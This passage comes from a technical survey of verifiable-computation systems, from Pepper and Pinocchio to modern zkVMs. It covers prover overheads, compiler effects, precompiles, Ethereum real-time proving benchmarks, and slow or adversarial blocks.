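The factor grows much larger when the computation makes an awkward circuit. Thaler also proved the number of nonzero entries in a list of about a million. This took 17 seconds, only 9 times as long as evaluating the circuit, but over 1,700 times as long as a simple loop, which finishes in less than a hundredth of a second. His circuits have no gate for comparing a number with zero. Instead they raise each entry to the power q − 1, where q = 2^61 − 1 is the size of the field. By Fermat's little theorem, the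 result is 1 for every nonzero entry and 0 for zero. Computing that power takes about 120 multiplications, where a processor makes one comparison. (Thaler notes that the factor would be smaller if one included the time to build the list from raw data.)

A bound on time also does not limit memory use. On a GPU, Thaler's prover took only 1.3 seconds for the 512-by-512 product, excluding circuit evaluation, but any larger product exhausted the card's 6 gigabytes of memory.

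Ron-Zewi and Rothblum's theorem comes with further conditions:

- The chance of accepting a false claim is a constant, which can be as small as one likes but does not shrink as the security requirement rises. If it were 1/2, reaching 100 bits of security would take 100 repetitions and multiply the prover's work by 100.
- The verifier is fast only after preprocessing that takes O(S) work and that it must keep secret from the prover.
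- The prover is built for one particular circuit. Merely reading the description of an arbitrary circuit would break the bound, because the description is about S log S bits long.

The theorem shows that the overhead does not have to grow with the length of the computation, but it does not supply a general-purpose SNARK with constant overhead.

### Pepper, Ginger and Zaatar

The first attempts to turn PCPs into working software came from a group at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011) proposed using them for cloud computing and for volunteer projects, where some participants return wrong answers. A year later the group presented Pepper. According to Setty, McPherson and colleagues (2012), it reduced the overhead of the theoretical protocols by 20 orders of magnitude.

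Pepper builds on a 2007 protocol by Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky. The proof is a list of numbers, and the verifier needs only a few weighted sums of them, using weights it chooses. The prover can therefore commit to the list and then compute those sums without writing out the whole list. In the simplest version, the list contains the product of every pair of values in the witness, so a witness of a million values produces a trillion products. A designer can leave out most of the pairs for some computations. In matrix multiplication, for example, the equations only multiply entries of one matrix by entries of the other. Pepper used shortcuts of this kind for certain computations. It also replaced circuits of logical gates with equations over a finite field, which are often far more concise.

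Pepper's users had to write the equations by hand. Its successor, Ginger, had a compiler, and *Taking proof-based verified computation a few steps closer to practicality* (Setty, Vu and colleagues, 2012) added comparisons, conditional branches, simple fractions and a parallel version for GPUs. To be efficient, Ginger still needed a special encoding for each kind of computation. *Resolving the Conflict Between Generality and Plausibility in Verified Computation* (Braun, Vu and colleagues) described the server's work at this stage as "immense" and practical only for computations hand-compiled into special forms. Their system, Zaatar (2013), removed this restriction with a more compact encoding that works for any set of equations.

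### Pinocchio

Zaatar's encoding came from Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova, and Pinocchio, also from 2013, uses it more directly. Take a circuit with two multiplications, a = 3 × 4 and b = (2 + 3) × a, so that a = 12 and b = 60. Assign the point x = 1 to the first multiplication and x = 2 to the second. Then choose three polynomials that pass through the left inputs, right inputs and outputs at those points:

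v(x) = 2x + 1, with v(1) = 3 and v(2) = 5

w(x) = 8x − 4, with w(1) = 4 and w(2) = 12

y(x) = 48x − 36, with y(1) = 12 and y(2) = 60.

Both multiplications are correct exactly when v(x)w(x) − y(x) is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, which means (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it. Here v(x)w(x) − y(x) = 16x² − 48x + 32 = 16(x − 1)(x − 2), so the quotient is 16 with no remainder. If the prover claimed that b was 61, the expression would equal −1 at x = 2, and the division would leave a remainder.

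A real circuit has a million such points, and the verifier tests the equation at one secret point s. During setup, someone chooses s and publishes the values of the basic polynomials at s, hidden in points on an elliptic curve. The prover can combine these curve points without learning s. In *Pinocchio*, Parno, Howell and colleagues used this method to produce a proof of 288 bytes, however long the computation. Someone who knows the secret numbers from the setup can typically check the proof in 10 milliseconds.

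Their measurements, on one laptop core, show that the slowdown depends strongly on the program. The baseline is the same C program, compiled normally and run with 32-bit integers.

| Program | Native time | Proving time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1,000 × 1,000 matrix times a vector | 12.4 ms | 0.9 s | 73 |
| Polynomial in five variables | 12.9 ms | 712 s | 55,000 |
| Product of two 110 × 110 matrices | 15.5 ms | 1,128 s | 73,000 |
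| Finding a small image in a larger one | 0.4 ms | 144 s | 360,000 |
| Fluid simulation on a lattice | 0.4 ms | 166 s | 410,000 |
| Shortest paths among 24 points | 0.3 ms | 850 s | 2.8 million |

(The last three factors are rough, because the published native times have only one significant digit.)

The fixed matrix does so well because multiplying by a constant needs no gate in this encoding. The million multiplications become additions, and the circuit has only 1,000 gates. With two variable matrices, each of the 1.33 million multiplications needs its own gate. The prover takes 0.8 milliseconds for each, much of it for elliptic-curve arithmetic, while the native program takes 12 nanoseconds. The shortest-paths algorithm does worst because it consists of additions and comparisons, and the circuit has to split two numbers into bits to compare them. It uses about 100 gates for each of the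 algorithm's 13,824 steps.

Parno and colleagues estimated that Pinocchio's prover was 19 to 60 times faster than Ginger's on matrix products. Multiplying that by the table's factor for two matrices gives Ginger a slowdown of very roughly 1 to 4 million times. Ginger was also less secure, since its settings gave a cheating prover up to a one-in-a-million chance of success, while Pinocchio aimed for 128-bit security.

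### Simulating a processor

Pinocchio's compiler writes out every pass through a loop, so the maximum number of passes must be fixed in advance. The memory cell that each instruction reads must also be fixed in advance. If the cell depended on the data, the circuit would have to include every cell the program might read, for every such access.

In *SNARKs for C* (2013), Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues designed a small processor called TinyRAM, wrote a compiler from a subset of C, and built a circuit that checks a record of the processor's run one step at a time. Because the run is already over, the circuit doesn't need the caches or branch prediction of a real chip. To check memory, the prover supplies a second copy of the record, sorted by memory address, so that each read comes directly after the previous use of the same cell. The circuit compares neighbouring entries and uses a network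 of switches to confirm that the second copy is a rearrangement of the first. For a run of T steps, the circuit has on the order of T log T gates, while earlier general methods needed T² in the worst case.

Each step takes about 1,200 gates for a TinyRAM processor with 16-bit words, 16 registers and a program of 100 instructions. On a machine with 48 cores, the prover handled a circuit of 2 million gates, enough for about 1,700 steps, in just under 15 minutes. TinyRAM needs 2 to 6 times as many steps as an ordinary x86 processor for the same program, so a 2.4-gigahertz x86 chip would run the program in roughly a third of a microsecond or less. Proving the computation therefore took several billion times as long as running it would, even with 48 cores.

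A circuit written for one task is much smaller than TinyRAM's because it contains only the operations that the task needs. TinyRAM's circuit must handle any instruction at every step. It has to find the current instruction, which takes about one gate for every instruction in the program, select the registers, allow for every operation that the processor can perform, and select the right result. In the configuration above, the arithmetic unit alone has 296 gates. Suppose the inner loop of a matrix product takes eight instructions to load two numbers, multiply them, add the result to a total and advance to the next pair. TinyRAM then needs almost 10,000 gates for each multiplication that Pinocchio handles with one.

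Other systems were designed to match a processor's generality without this overhead. Pantry, which extended Zaatar and Pinocchio, checked each memory access by proving a hash, which Walfish and Blumberg estimated took tens of thousands of times as much work as a basic arithmetic operation. Its successor, Buffet, used TinyRAM's sorting method for memory but still compiled each program into its own circuit. It could run most C programs with orders of magnitude less work than either Pantry or TinyRAM.

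### When the verifier comes out ahead

Pepper, Ginger and Zaatar also burdened the verifier, because preparing its questions took at least as much work as running the computation. The verifier could save work only by reusing the same questions across many runs. But the prover must not see the questions before it commits to its proofs, so the verifier had to collect a batch of runs of the same program on different inputs and wait for commitments to all the proofs before asking them. It could not check any answer until the batch was complete. Pinocchio's setup hides the questions inside the curve points, so the verifier can reuse them indefinitely and check each answer as soon as it arrives.

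For the product of two 110-by-110 matrices, Parno and colleagues report a setup of 299.3 seconds, a private check of 15.4 milliseconds and a native time of 15.5 milliseconds. The client therefore breaks even after

299.3 / (0.0155 − 0.0154) ≈ 3 million runs.

The client could compute those 3 million products itself in 13 hours, while the server would need 107 years of processor time to prove them. The break-even point is also very sensitive to rounding. The true saving per run could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.2 milliseconds, so the client might break even after 1.5 million runs or after many times more than 3 million. A public check, by someone who does not know the secret numbers, takes 882 milliseconds for this program and never saves time. With the fixed matrix, by contrast, setup takes 1.5 seconds and each private check saves 2.3 milliseconds, so the client saves time overall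 after about 650 runs.

Walfish and Blumberg's group reimplemented the main systems and ran them on the same hardware. The table gives their results for multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices, along with the slower of their two baselines, a program that keeps every digit and takes 103 milliseconds. CMT is the protocol of Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler. The TinyRAM figures are extrapolations, because the machine could not handle a run that long.

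| System | Time per check | Runs needed to break even | Programs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 36 ms | 1 | Regular parallel circuits |
| Thaler | 12 ms | 1 | Regular parallel circuits |
| Zaatar | 26 ms | thousands | Programs with bounded loops |
| Pinocchio | 10 ms | thousands | Programs with bounded loops |
| Ginger | 14 ms | 980,000 | Repetitive programs with few branches |
| TinyRAM | 10 ms | 265 million | C programs in general |

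The break-even points differ far more than the checking times because the setup times do. TinyRAM breaks even after 265 million runs, each saving 93 milliseconds, which implies a setup of more than nine months of processor time. However, different programs can share the setup. *Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version in which the circuit depends only on a limit on the running time, not on the program.

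None of the systems ever breaks even at this size against the floating-point baseline of 3.5 milliseconds, because every check takes longer than the multiplication. Larger matrices would help, since checking time grows with the square of the width and native multiplication time with the cube. If Thaler's 12 milliseconds scaled this way, his verifier would start to save time at a width of about 440.

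All these thresholds are based only on the client's time. If the prover's work is included, as Wahby and colleagues recommend, outsourcing with the general-purpose systems could not have saved computation overall, however many runs there were. Walfish and Blumberg defended such outsourcing when the server has spare computing capacity, correctness matters far more than overhead, or the client lacks the data to do the work itself.

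### From prototypes to products

In 2015 Walfish and Blumberg still called these systems "basically toys", though they expected real applications within a few years. The first commercial application came in 2016 with Zcash, a cryptocurrency that lets users hide the parties to a payment and its amount. Zcash based its original circuit on Pinocchio, according to eid-privacy's page on that system.

Private payments can tolerate a slow prover because the computation is small. Pinocchio took 15.7 seconds to prove a single hash that a laptop computes in less than a tenth of a millisecond. That is far too slow to save work, but someone making a private payment might accept the wait. The other computers on the network could not redo the calculation themselves because they do not have the secret data. In rollups, which followed around 2020, a slow prover is justified instead because one proof spares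 many other computers from rerunning the transactions.

Groth16 (2016), Pinocchio's direct successor, shortened the proof but still needed a separate setup for each circuit. Any change to the program requires a new setup with a new secret, and anyone who keeps a copy of that secret can forge proofs. Setup also limits the size of the circuit. The storage network Filecoin uses Groth16 for circuits of about a billion gates, but a setup of that size was infeasible, so its provers split each circuit into smaller ones and produce about ten proofs.

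Two later kinds of system removed this burden. Plonk (2019) and its relatives use a single setup for all circuits up to some maximum size. Hash-based systems such as STARKs (2018) need no secret, because their commitments consist only of hashes. In both kinds, someone still has to process each new program once to produce the short key for checking it, but this step uses no secret, so anyone can repeat it to verify the key.

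Linear-time provers also became more general. Libra (2019) reached O(S) for any layered arithmetic circuit, without Thaler's condition on the wiring. Brakedown (2021) replaced Reed-Solomon codes, which take O(n log n) steps to encode, with codes that take O(n). But its proofs are much larger, and the log n factor it removes is only 24 for a codeword of 16.8 million symbols. Reed-Solomon codes have remained common, and Solberg's prover uses them.

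## Proving ordinary programs instruction by instruction

A zkVM proves the execution of ordinary compiled programs, written in languages such as Rust or C, one machine instruction at a time. The same circuits work for every program, so nobody has to design and check a new circuit whenever the code changes. TinyRAM worked this way in 2013, with a prover overhead of several billion times native execution. Most current zkVMs come from companies that serve blockchains, including Succinct (SP1), RISC Zero and Axiom (OpenVM). Microsoft entered the field in October 2026 with Magnetar, which *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) presents as a general tool for checking computing results.

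### From source code to one proof

A compiler turns the housing cooperative's program, which totals a million meter readings, into instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design with a small set of simple instructions. The main loop has four instructions: load a reading from memory, add it to the total, move to the next address, and jump back if any readings remain. The zkVM then emulates a RISC-V processor and records what each instruction did. This record, the execution trace, has about 4 million rows for this program. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) allows for traces of up to a billion instructions.

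The prover next has to show that each row follows from the one before. TinyRAM's circuit made room for every possible operation at every step. Current zkVMs sort the rows by kind and send each kind to its own small circuit, or chip, so an addition no longer carries the burden of a multiplier. Even so, adding two 32-bit numbers *a* and *b* takes several equations, because the sum can exceed a 31-bit field. One common method splits the numbers into bytes and adds them as a child would, with carries:

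a₀ + b₀ = c₀ + 256·k₀

a₁ + b₁ + k₀ = c₁ + 256·k₁

and so on for the other two bytes. Each carry k must satisfy k(k − 1) = 0, which forces it to be 0 or 1, and lookups show that each byte of the result lies between 0 and 255. A further lookup shows that this instruction really stands at this place in the program. An addition that occupies a processor for a third of a nanosecond thus leaves the prover with dozens of numbers to commit to.

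Memory needs its own argument, since nothing in these equations prevents the prover from inventing the value that a load returns. TinyRAM's prover sorted all memory accesses by address. A method now in wide use works more like a library with one copy of each book. For every memory cell there is one current record, consisting of the address, the value and the time of the last access. Each access takes out the old record and puts back a new one. Suppose cell 500 starts at 0, the program writes 7 there at time 3, and it reads the cell at time 8:

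| Time | Record taken out | Record put back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (500, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (500, 0, 0) | (500, 7, 3) |
| 8 | (500, 7, 3) | (500, 7, 8) |
| End | (500, 7, 8) | |

The two columns contain the same records. If the prover claimed that the read returned 9, it would have to take out (500, 9, 3), which was never put in. To show that the columns match, the prover can use the same sums of fractions as LogUp, adding a fraction for each record put back and subtracting one for each record taken out. It must also show that each old time is earlier than the new one, or a read could return a value that the program only writes later.

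A trace of hundreds of millions of rows is too large to prove in one piece, so the zkVM cuts it into segments and proves them separately, on as many GPUs as are available. Each proof records the processor's state at the start and end of its segment. The zkVM then combines the proofs recursively in a tree. Each step verifies two or more proofs, checks that each segment begins in the state where the previous one ended, and produces a single proof covering them all. The verifier receives the proof at the root of the tree.

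*Faster zkVM proofs*, which presents the prover powdr-wasm, reports that OpenVM took 120.8 seconds on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, to prove 25,000 runs of the hash function Keccak as plain RISC-V instructions. The trace had 52.7 billion cells, split into 77 segments. Proving took 4.8 milliseconds per hash, while an ordinary processor computes a hash in less than a microsecond. Loads and stores took up 15 billion of the cells. RISC-V has only 32 registers, so compiled code keeps moving values out to memory and back. Powdr-wasm gives each function as many registers as it needs, which a physical chip could not do, and the time fell to 76.7 seconds.

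### Compilers made for a different machine

Compilers optimise code for physical processors, whose quirks a zkVM does not share. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) by running 58 programs on RISC Zero and SP1 under 71 settings of LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind Rust and many C compilers.

On a physical chip, a division takes much longer than a shift or an addition, so LLVM replaces some divisions with a series of shifts and additions. This made the test code run 3.5 times faster on an ordinary x86 processor but take 40% longer to prove on RISC Zero, because every instruction takes nearly the same time to prove in a zkVM and there were now more of them. Removing a branch had a similar effect. Physical processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong,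 so branch-free code ran 2.2 times faster on x86. A zkVM doesn't predict branches, and the branch-free code took 18% longer to prove on RISC Zero.

Memory also behaves differently in a zkVM, which has no caches, so scattered reads are not slower in themselves. But RISC Zero moves memory in and out in pages, and each transfer takes about 1,130 cycles. In one program, a standard loop optimisation added so many transfers that proving took 2.7 times as long.

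The ordinary optimisation levels still help, cutting proving time by about half on average compared with unoptimised code. Gassmann and colleagues used a search program to try combinations of settings for each program. The best result was 2.2 times faster than LLVM's standard high setting, -O3. Typical gains were much smaller, averaging 17% in a suite of scientific programs. In cryptographic programs, proving improved by 3.5% on RISC Zero and 6.8% on SP1. When they altered LLVM itself to suit zkVMs in general, execution inside the zkVM improved by an average of 4.6% on RISC Zero and 1% on SP1. Better compilation is worthwhile for a program that someone will prove millions of times, but it does little to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

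The search also uncovered a more worrying problem, a bug in SP1. Under one combination of settings, SP1 silently stopped halfway through a program and still produced a proof that passed verification. The early stop made the settings appear to cut the program's cycle count by 59%. Stronger cryptography would not have caught the bug, because the proof was a valid proof of the incomplete run. Succinct has since fixed it.

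### Precompiles

The cryptographic programs gained little from the compiler because most of their work ran in precompiles instead of as ordinary instructions. A precompile is a special-purpose circuit inside a zkVM for one frequent operation that is otherwise slow to prove, such as a hash or a signature check. The program calls it like a function, and one call replaces thousands of rows of trace.

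How much a precompile saves depends on the program. Suppose one reduces the work of proving hashes by a factor of 100. If a program spends 90% of its instructions on hashing, its total proving work falls from 100 units to 10.9, about a ninth of the original. If it spends only 10% on hashing, the total falls to 90.1. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, a comparison on Ethereum's research forum, found that RISC Zero took about 12 times as long as SP1 to prove Ethereum's Keccak operation but was about 10 times faster at SHA-256, probably because each zkVM had a precompile that the other lacked. An average over several programs therefore mostly reflects which ones the tester picked, and either company could choose a benchmark that accurately shows its own zkVM to be about ten times faster.

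Precompiles also make it harder to compare versions of one system. When Succinct replaced its SP1 Turbo prover with SP1 Hypercube, proving became up to five times faster for simple loops but only up to twice as fast for Ethereum blocks, which already relied heavily on precompiles.

In his roadmap for a16z crypto, Thaler argues against relying on hand-written precompiles. He says that they are almost certainly full of bugs unless they have been formally verified, that developers have to rewrite their code to call them, and that passing data in and out offsets much of the gain in more varied programs. They also can't use the program's memory directly. But he expects them to matter in the long run, once software can generate and verify them automatically. Ethereum's developers have less reason to wait for that, since hashing and signature checks make up most of the work in a block and the same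 few functions recur in every block.

### Thaler's estimate and targets

In that March 2025 roadmap, Thaler put the overhead of zkVMs at a factor of close to one million, measured in processor cycles. He said this had not changed in a year, despite frequent announcements of large speed-ups. GPUs and precompiles, which he excluded from that figure, can together easily make a prover 50 times faster.

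He then set out stages by which to judge progress:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speed 1 | At most 100,000 times native, on one processor thread, without precompiles |
| Speed 2 | At most 10,000 times native, with limits on proof size and checking time |
| Speed 3 | Under 1,000 times native, using automatically generated and formally verified precompiles |
| Memory 1 | Speed 1 in under 2 gigabytes of memory, with zero knowledge |
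| Memory 2 | Speed 1 in under 200 megabytes |

On a 3-gigahertz laptop, the first speed stage requires proving 30,000 RISC-V instructions a second. Thaler expected a few zkVMs to get there during 2025 and to reach a 10,000-fold overhead within two years, although he thought the second step might need ideas nobody had published yet. He considered overheads near or below 10,000-fold necessary for wide use.

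### The Ethereum record

Ethereum provides the longest public record of zkVM performance, because many teams prove the same blocks and publish their times. The network's validators, the computers that approve new blocks, currently check each block by rerunning all its transactions. The Ethereum Foundation wants them to check a proof instead. The program to prove is most of an ordinary Ethereum client, plus code that checks the accounts and balances it receives as input against a hash of the network's state. Ethereum measures the work in a block in gas, a unit used to calculate fees. Each operation uses a fixed amount of gas, and a gas limit caps the total per block.

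*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) explains how the Ethereum Foundation chose its targets for real-time proving. Blocks are 12 seconds apart, and data takes about 1.5 seconds to spread through the network, which leaves roughly 10 seconds for the proof. A prover may cost at most $100,000 and draw at most 10 kilowatts, so that some enthusiasts can run one at home. Anyone already running a validator had about $80,000 at stake, and many houses have a 10-kilowatt supply. The code must be open source, and the proof must be at most 300 kibibytes with 128 bits of security, though 100 bits would be accepted at first. Validators would check perhaps three proofs of each block, from different zkVMs, to guard against bugs, and somebody would have to pay for all three.

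The table tracks the record, starting with the first system to prove most blocks within 12 seconds. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the average time.

| System | Date | GPUs | Gas limit | Blocks proved in time | Cost | GPU-seconds per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube | May 2025 | about 160 RTX 4090 | 36 million | 93% in 12 s | $300,000–400,000 to build | 1,650 |
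| Pico Prism | Oct 2025 | 64 | 36 million | 98.9% in 10 s | $128,000 to build | 387 |
| Pico Prism | Oct 2025 | 64 | 45 million | 96.8% in 10 s | $128,000 to build | 442 |
| SP1 Hypercube | Nov 2025 | 16 RTX 5090 | not stated | 99.7% in 12 s; 95.4% in 10 s | not stated | not stated |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta | Apr 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 | 60 million | 99% in 7.9 s | about $0.01 a block | 75 |
| OpenVM 2.0 | Jul 2026 | 8 RTX 5090 | 60 million | 99% in 9.8 s | not stated | 43 |
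| OpenVM 2.1 Preview | Jul 2026 | 4 RTX 5090 | 60 million | 99% in 9.7 s | not stated | 20 |

The OpenVM rows are directly comparable because Axiom timed all three versions on the same 7,200 blocks, one day of Ethereum, with 100 bits of proven security and proofs under 300 kilobytes. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) reports an average of 4.7 seconds on those blocks and 4.4 seconds in live operation. *Releasing OpenVM 2.0 to Production* (Sun, 2026) reports 5.4 seconds on half as many GPUs, and *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports 5.0 seconds on a quarter as many. Much of the last gain came from the first step, running the program to record its trace. Version 2.1 speeds this up by translating the RISC-V program into C and compiling that for the host processor.

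Comparisons across companies are much looser. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* announcement uses a limit of 12 seconds, not 10, and excludes the time to fetch the account data the prover needs. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM 'SP1 Hypercube,' claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports 200 GPUs for the same test and a proof of about 1 megabyte, more than three times the Foundation's limit. Four Pillars, a research firm that gives the figures for Brevis's Pico Prism prover, values Succinct's cluster at $256,000, well below Succinct's own estimate. The 2025 results also come from smaller blocks. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* uses a random sample of 954 blocks from another period. Estimating the cost of one proof from the price of a cluster also requires assumptions about how long the machines will last and how busy they will be.

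GPU-seconds per block fell about eightyfold in 14 months, partly because the later cards are faster and partly because the later runs used fewer GPUs. OpenVM 2.1 averages 5.0 seconds per block on 4 GPUs and 2.4 seconds on 16, so quadrupling the GPUs only about doubles the speed and nearly doubles the GPU-seconds per block.

The record has since been broken again. EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026) reports that the company ZKsync proved 7,200 consecutive blocks on a single GPU in October 2026, 99% of them in under 10 seconds. The improvement over OpenVM's result on four GPUs is hard to judge without the GPU model, gas limit and security level.

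By December 2025 the Foundation considered the speed target met. Ethproofs (2025), the Foundation team that tracks these provers, counted four teams that proved 99% of blocks within 10 seconds on hardware within the price and power limits. Sixteen RTX 5090s draw about 9 kilowatts at their rated maximum, which explains why so many teams chose to use sixteen. Estimates of how much the cost of a proof fell that year differ more. Ethproofs reports both a fifteenfold fall and a drop from $1.69 to under a cent, which is more than 169-fold, while Kadianakis reports a 45-fold fall. These figures must have different starting points or refer to different provers.

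Company announcements can also overstate whether a system has met the targets. In January, Sun (2026) wrote in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* that OpenVM had reached the Foundation's performance targets, with 99% of blocks proved in 11.8 seconds. That is shorter than the interval between blocks but longer than the 10-second target, which OpenVM met in April.

Security took longer. Kadianakis set a deadline of May 2026 for 100 bits of proven security with proofs of up to 600 kibibytes. A second deadline, at the end of 2026, was for 128 bits, proofs of up to 300 kibibytes and a formal argument that the recursion is sound. OpenVM 2.1 was still at 100 bits in July. Ethproofs tightened its own speed target to 8 seconds. OpenVM 2.1 meets this target with 16 GPUs, proving 99% of blocks within 3.7 seconds, but does not meet it with four.

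Validators do not yet rely on the proofs. In a trial on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, 16 GPUs produced proofs in six to seven seconds, half of them for one Ethereum client and half for another. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that they had made more than 36,000 proofs by late October 2026, but that the validators still ran every transaction themselves.

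### What overhead do these records imply?

None of the Ethereum results comes with an overhead factor, but we can estimate one from the number of instructions. Rothblum told The Block that SP1 Hypercube handles over 600 million RISC-V cycles per block. A 3-gigahertz core that completes one instruction per cycle would run them in 0.2 seconds. SP1 took 10.3 seconds on average, so the wall-clock factor is

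10.3 / 0.2 ≈ 50.

The cluster had 160 GPUs, which brings the total to 1,648 GPU-seconds, and the factor in processor-seconds is

1,648 / 0.2 ≈ 8,000.

The true factors are probably higher, because 600 million cycles looks more like a full block than an average one. In *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues ran 100 consecutive Ethereum blocks through SP1 and counted an average of 290 million cycles per block. If the blocks in Succinct's test had the same average, the factors would be about 110 and 17,000.

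Chaliasos and colleagues proved their blocks on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Each block took 319 seconds and cost $0.45, an overhead factor of about 3,300 in processor-seconds. Succinct's cluster was about 30 times faster but used five times as many GPU-seconds. The comparison is rough because the cards and software differ, but it suggests that much of the cluster's overhead came from proving blocks faster.

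Axiom gives no cycle counts for its blocks, but it publishes OpenVM's speed on CoreMark, a standard small-processor test consisting of ordinary tasks such as sorting lists and multiplying matrices. Sun reports 19.4 million cycles a second on one RTX 5090 and 964 million on 64 of them.

| OpenVM 2.0 Beta on CoreMark | Wall-clock factor | Processor-second factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 155 | 155 |
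| 64 GPUs | 3.1 | 199 |

With 64 GPUs, proving a program can take only about three times as long as running it on one processor core. In January, the same test on 16 GPUs gave a factor of about 345, measured in processor-seconds.

These factors understate the prover's overhead. A modern core often completes several instructions per cycle, and accounting for that would multiply every factor by two to four. A GPU also costs far more than a core. Sun's figure of one cent per block implies about 50 cents per GPU-hour. At that price, and with a core at 3.6 cents an hour as in the invented example at the start, a factor of 155 in processor-seconds becomes about 2,100 in dollars.

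CoreMark and an Ethereum block are different workloads, so the fall from 8,000 to 155 doesn't measure a single year's progress. Counting cycles also understates the work in an Ethereum block, since a precompile call adds few cycles but still needs a large circuit. ZKsync made a fairer comparison in 2025 by timing several zkVMs on one Nvidia H100, without recursion. SP1 Turbo proved 3.45 million cycles a second, RISC Zero 1.1 million and ZKsync's own Airbender 21.8 million. Compared with the same 3-gigahertz core, they were slower by factors of about 870, 2,700 and 140 respectively. Airbender, the fastest, was already close to the speed OpenVM reached in 2026, although it ran on a much more expensive card.

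The figure of 155 also doesn't mean that OpenVM has passed Thaler's third stage, because he counts work on a single processor thread. OpenVM on its GPU proves about 650 times as many instructions per second as his first stage requires from one thread. If the GPU does this kind of arithmetic 650 times as fast as one thread, OpenVM has only just reached an overhead of 100,000 by his measure. GPUs have enough arithmetic units to make that plausible, so his estimate of a million and today's much smaller factors may describe fairly similar software.

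Money offers another check. Thaler reckoned that an Ethereum node does about $25 worth of computing a year, while proving every block cost somewhat under a million dollars, a factor of up to 40,000. At a cent for each of 2.6 million blocks, the bill is now about $26,000, or roughly 1,000 times the cost of running them. (Blocks have grown since he wrote, so the real factor is probably lower.)

Large neural networks are still too slow to prove this way. A model with 32 billion parameters does about 32 billion multiply-adds per token. At eight instructions per multiply-add, OpenVM on one GPU would need about 3.7 hours per token. It would need longer if the model used floating-point numbers, which a zkVM has to emulate with integer instructions. Solberg's specialised prover takes about a minute and a half for 4,096 tokens. A zkVM can be combined with a specialised prover, since OpenVM 2.0 can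 verify another system's proof inside its own, which adds about a second for one proof. Sun suggests proving the model in a custom circuit and using ordinary code to prepare the inputs and outputs.

### Blocks that are hard to prove

All the records so far describe typical blocks. But anyone can send transactions to Ethereum, and someone who wanted to delay the provers would choose the ones that take longest to prove. Gas prices offer little protection, because Ethereum's developers set them according to how long each operation takes on an ordinary processor.

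Chaliasos and colleagues built such blocks for rollups. They filled each one with a single resource-intensive operation, repeated up to a limit of 36 million gas, and proved the block with SP1 on their A100.

| Main operation in the block | Cycles | Proving time | Compared with an average block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real block | 0.29 billion | 5.3 minutes | 1 |
| Multiplying elliptic-curve points | 0.27 billion | 3.3 minutes | 0.6 |
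| SHA-256 hashes | 2.1 billion | 25 minutes | 4.7 |
| Recovering a signer's key from a signature | 0.65 billion | 29 minutes | 5.4 |
| Elliptic-curve pairings | 1.9 billion | 66 minutes | 12 |
| Raising large numbers to large powers | 26.6 billion | 8.5 hours (estimated) | 96 |

The attack blocks use about twice as much gas as the average real one, which accounts for a factor of two of the difference between them. The estimate in the last row comes from the cycle count, because the prover crashed after almost three hours. At the fees the study assumes for a rollup, the attacker would pay $0.80 for that block and the operator would spend about $43 trying to prove it.

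Cycle counts predict such blocks only roughly. The signature block has a third as many cycles as the one full of SHA-256 hashes but took longer to prove, probably because the zkVM does signature arithmetic in precompiles. Measurements of single operations are even more misleading. JUMPDEST, which only marks a place in a program, seemed to take over 1,000 cycles per unit of gas when measured on its own, but a block full of JUMPDESTs took only 25.

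Slow blocks also occur without any attacker. *The Hunt*, an analysis posted to Ethereum's research forum, searched proving times reported by several teams and found 228 cases in which a real block took much longer to prove than others with similar gas, typically two to four times as long. These blocks used more modular multiplication, elliptic-curve operations and checks of polynomial commitments. A prover that averages 5 seconds would miss its deadline on many blocks like these.

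The Foundation's 99% target allows 72 late blocks a day, and Gold expressly left the slowest real blocks and deliberate attacks to later changes in Ethereum's rules. Hagopian (2025), in *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum*, therefore describes a separate set of worst-case tests, with blocks that use all their gas on one operation or exploit a known weakness in the rules. If a test block takes too long, either the zkVM's developers can still optimise that operation, perhaps with a precompile, or it is inherently slow to prove and Ethereum has to charge more gas for it.

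Rollups have tried several ways of charging for proofs. ZKsync Era sets its own gas prices to match proving costs, at the risk of breaking programs that assume Ethereum's prices. Polygon zkEVM charged for the actual proving work after running a transaction. This protected the operator from losses, but it left users unsure what they would pay and did not address delays. Chaliasos and colleagues prefer a separate proving fee in addition to the execution fee. This would keep Ethereum's gas prices intact, but someone must first measure what each operation costs to prove, and those costs change with every new version of the prover.

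## What graphics processors and custom chips have gained

A prover spends most of its time encoding, hashing and folding long lists. Each of these steps repeats one operation on up to millions of values, and the result for one value rarely depends on another's. GPUs suit this work because they have thousands of arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction together. Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *ZKProphet* that GPUs produce Groth16 proofs up to about 200 times as fast as a server with two 64-core processors.

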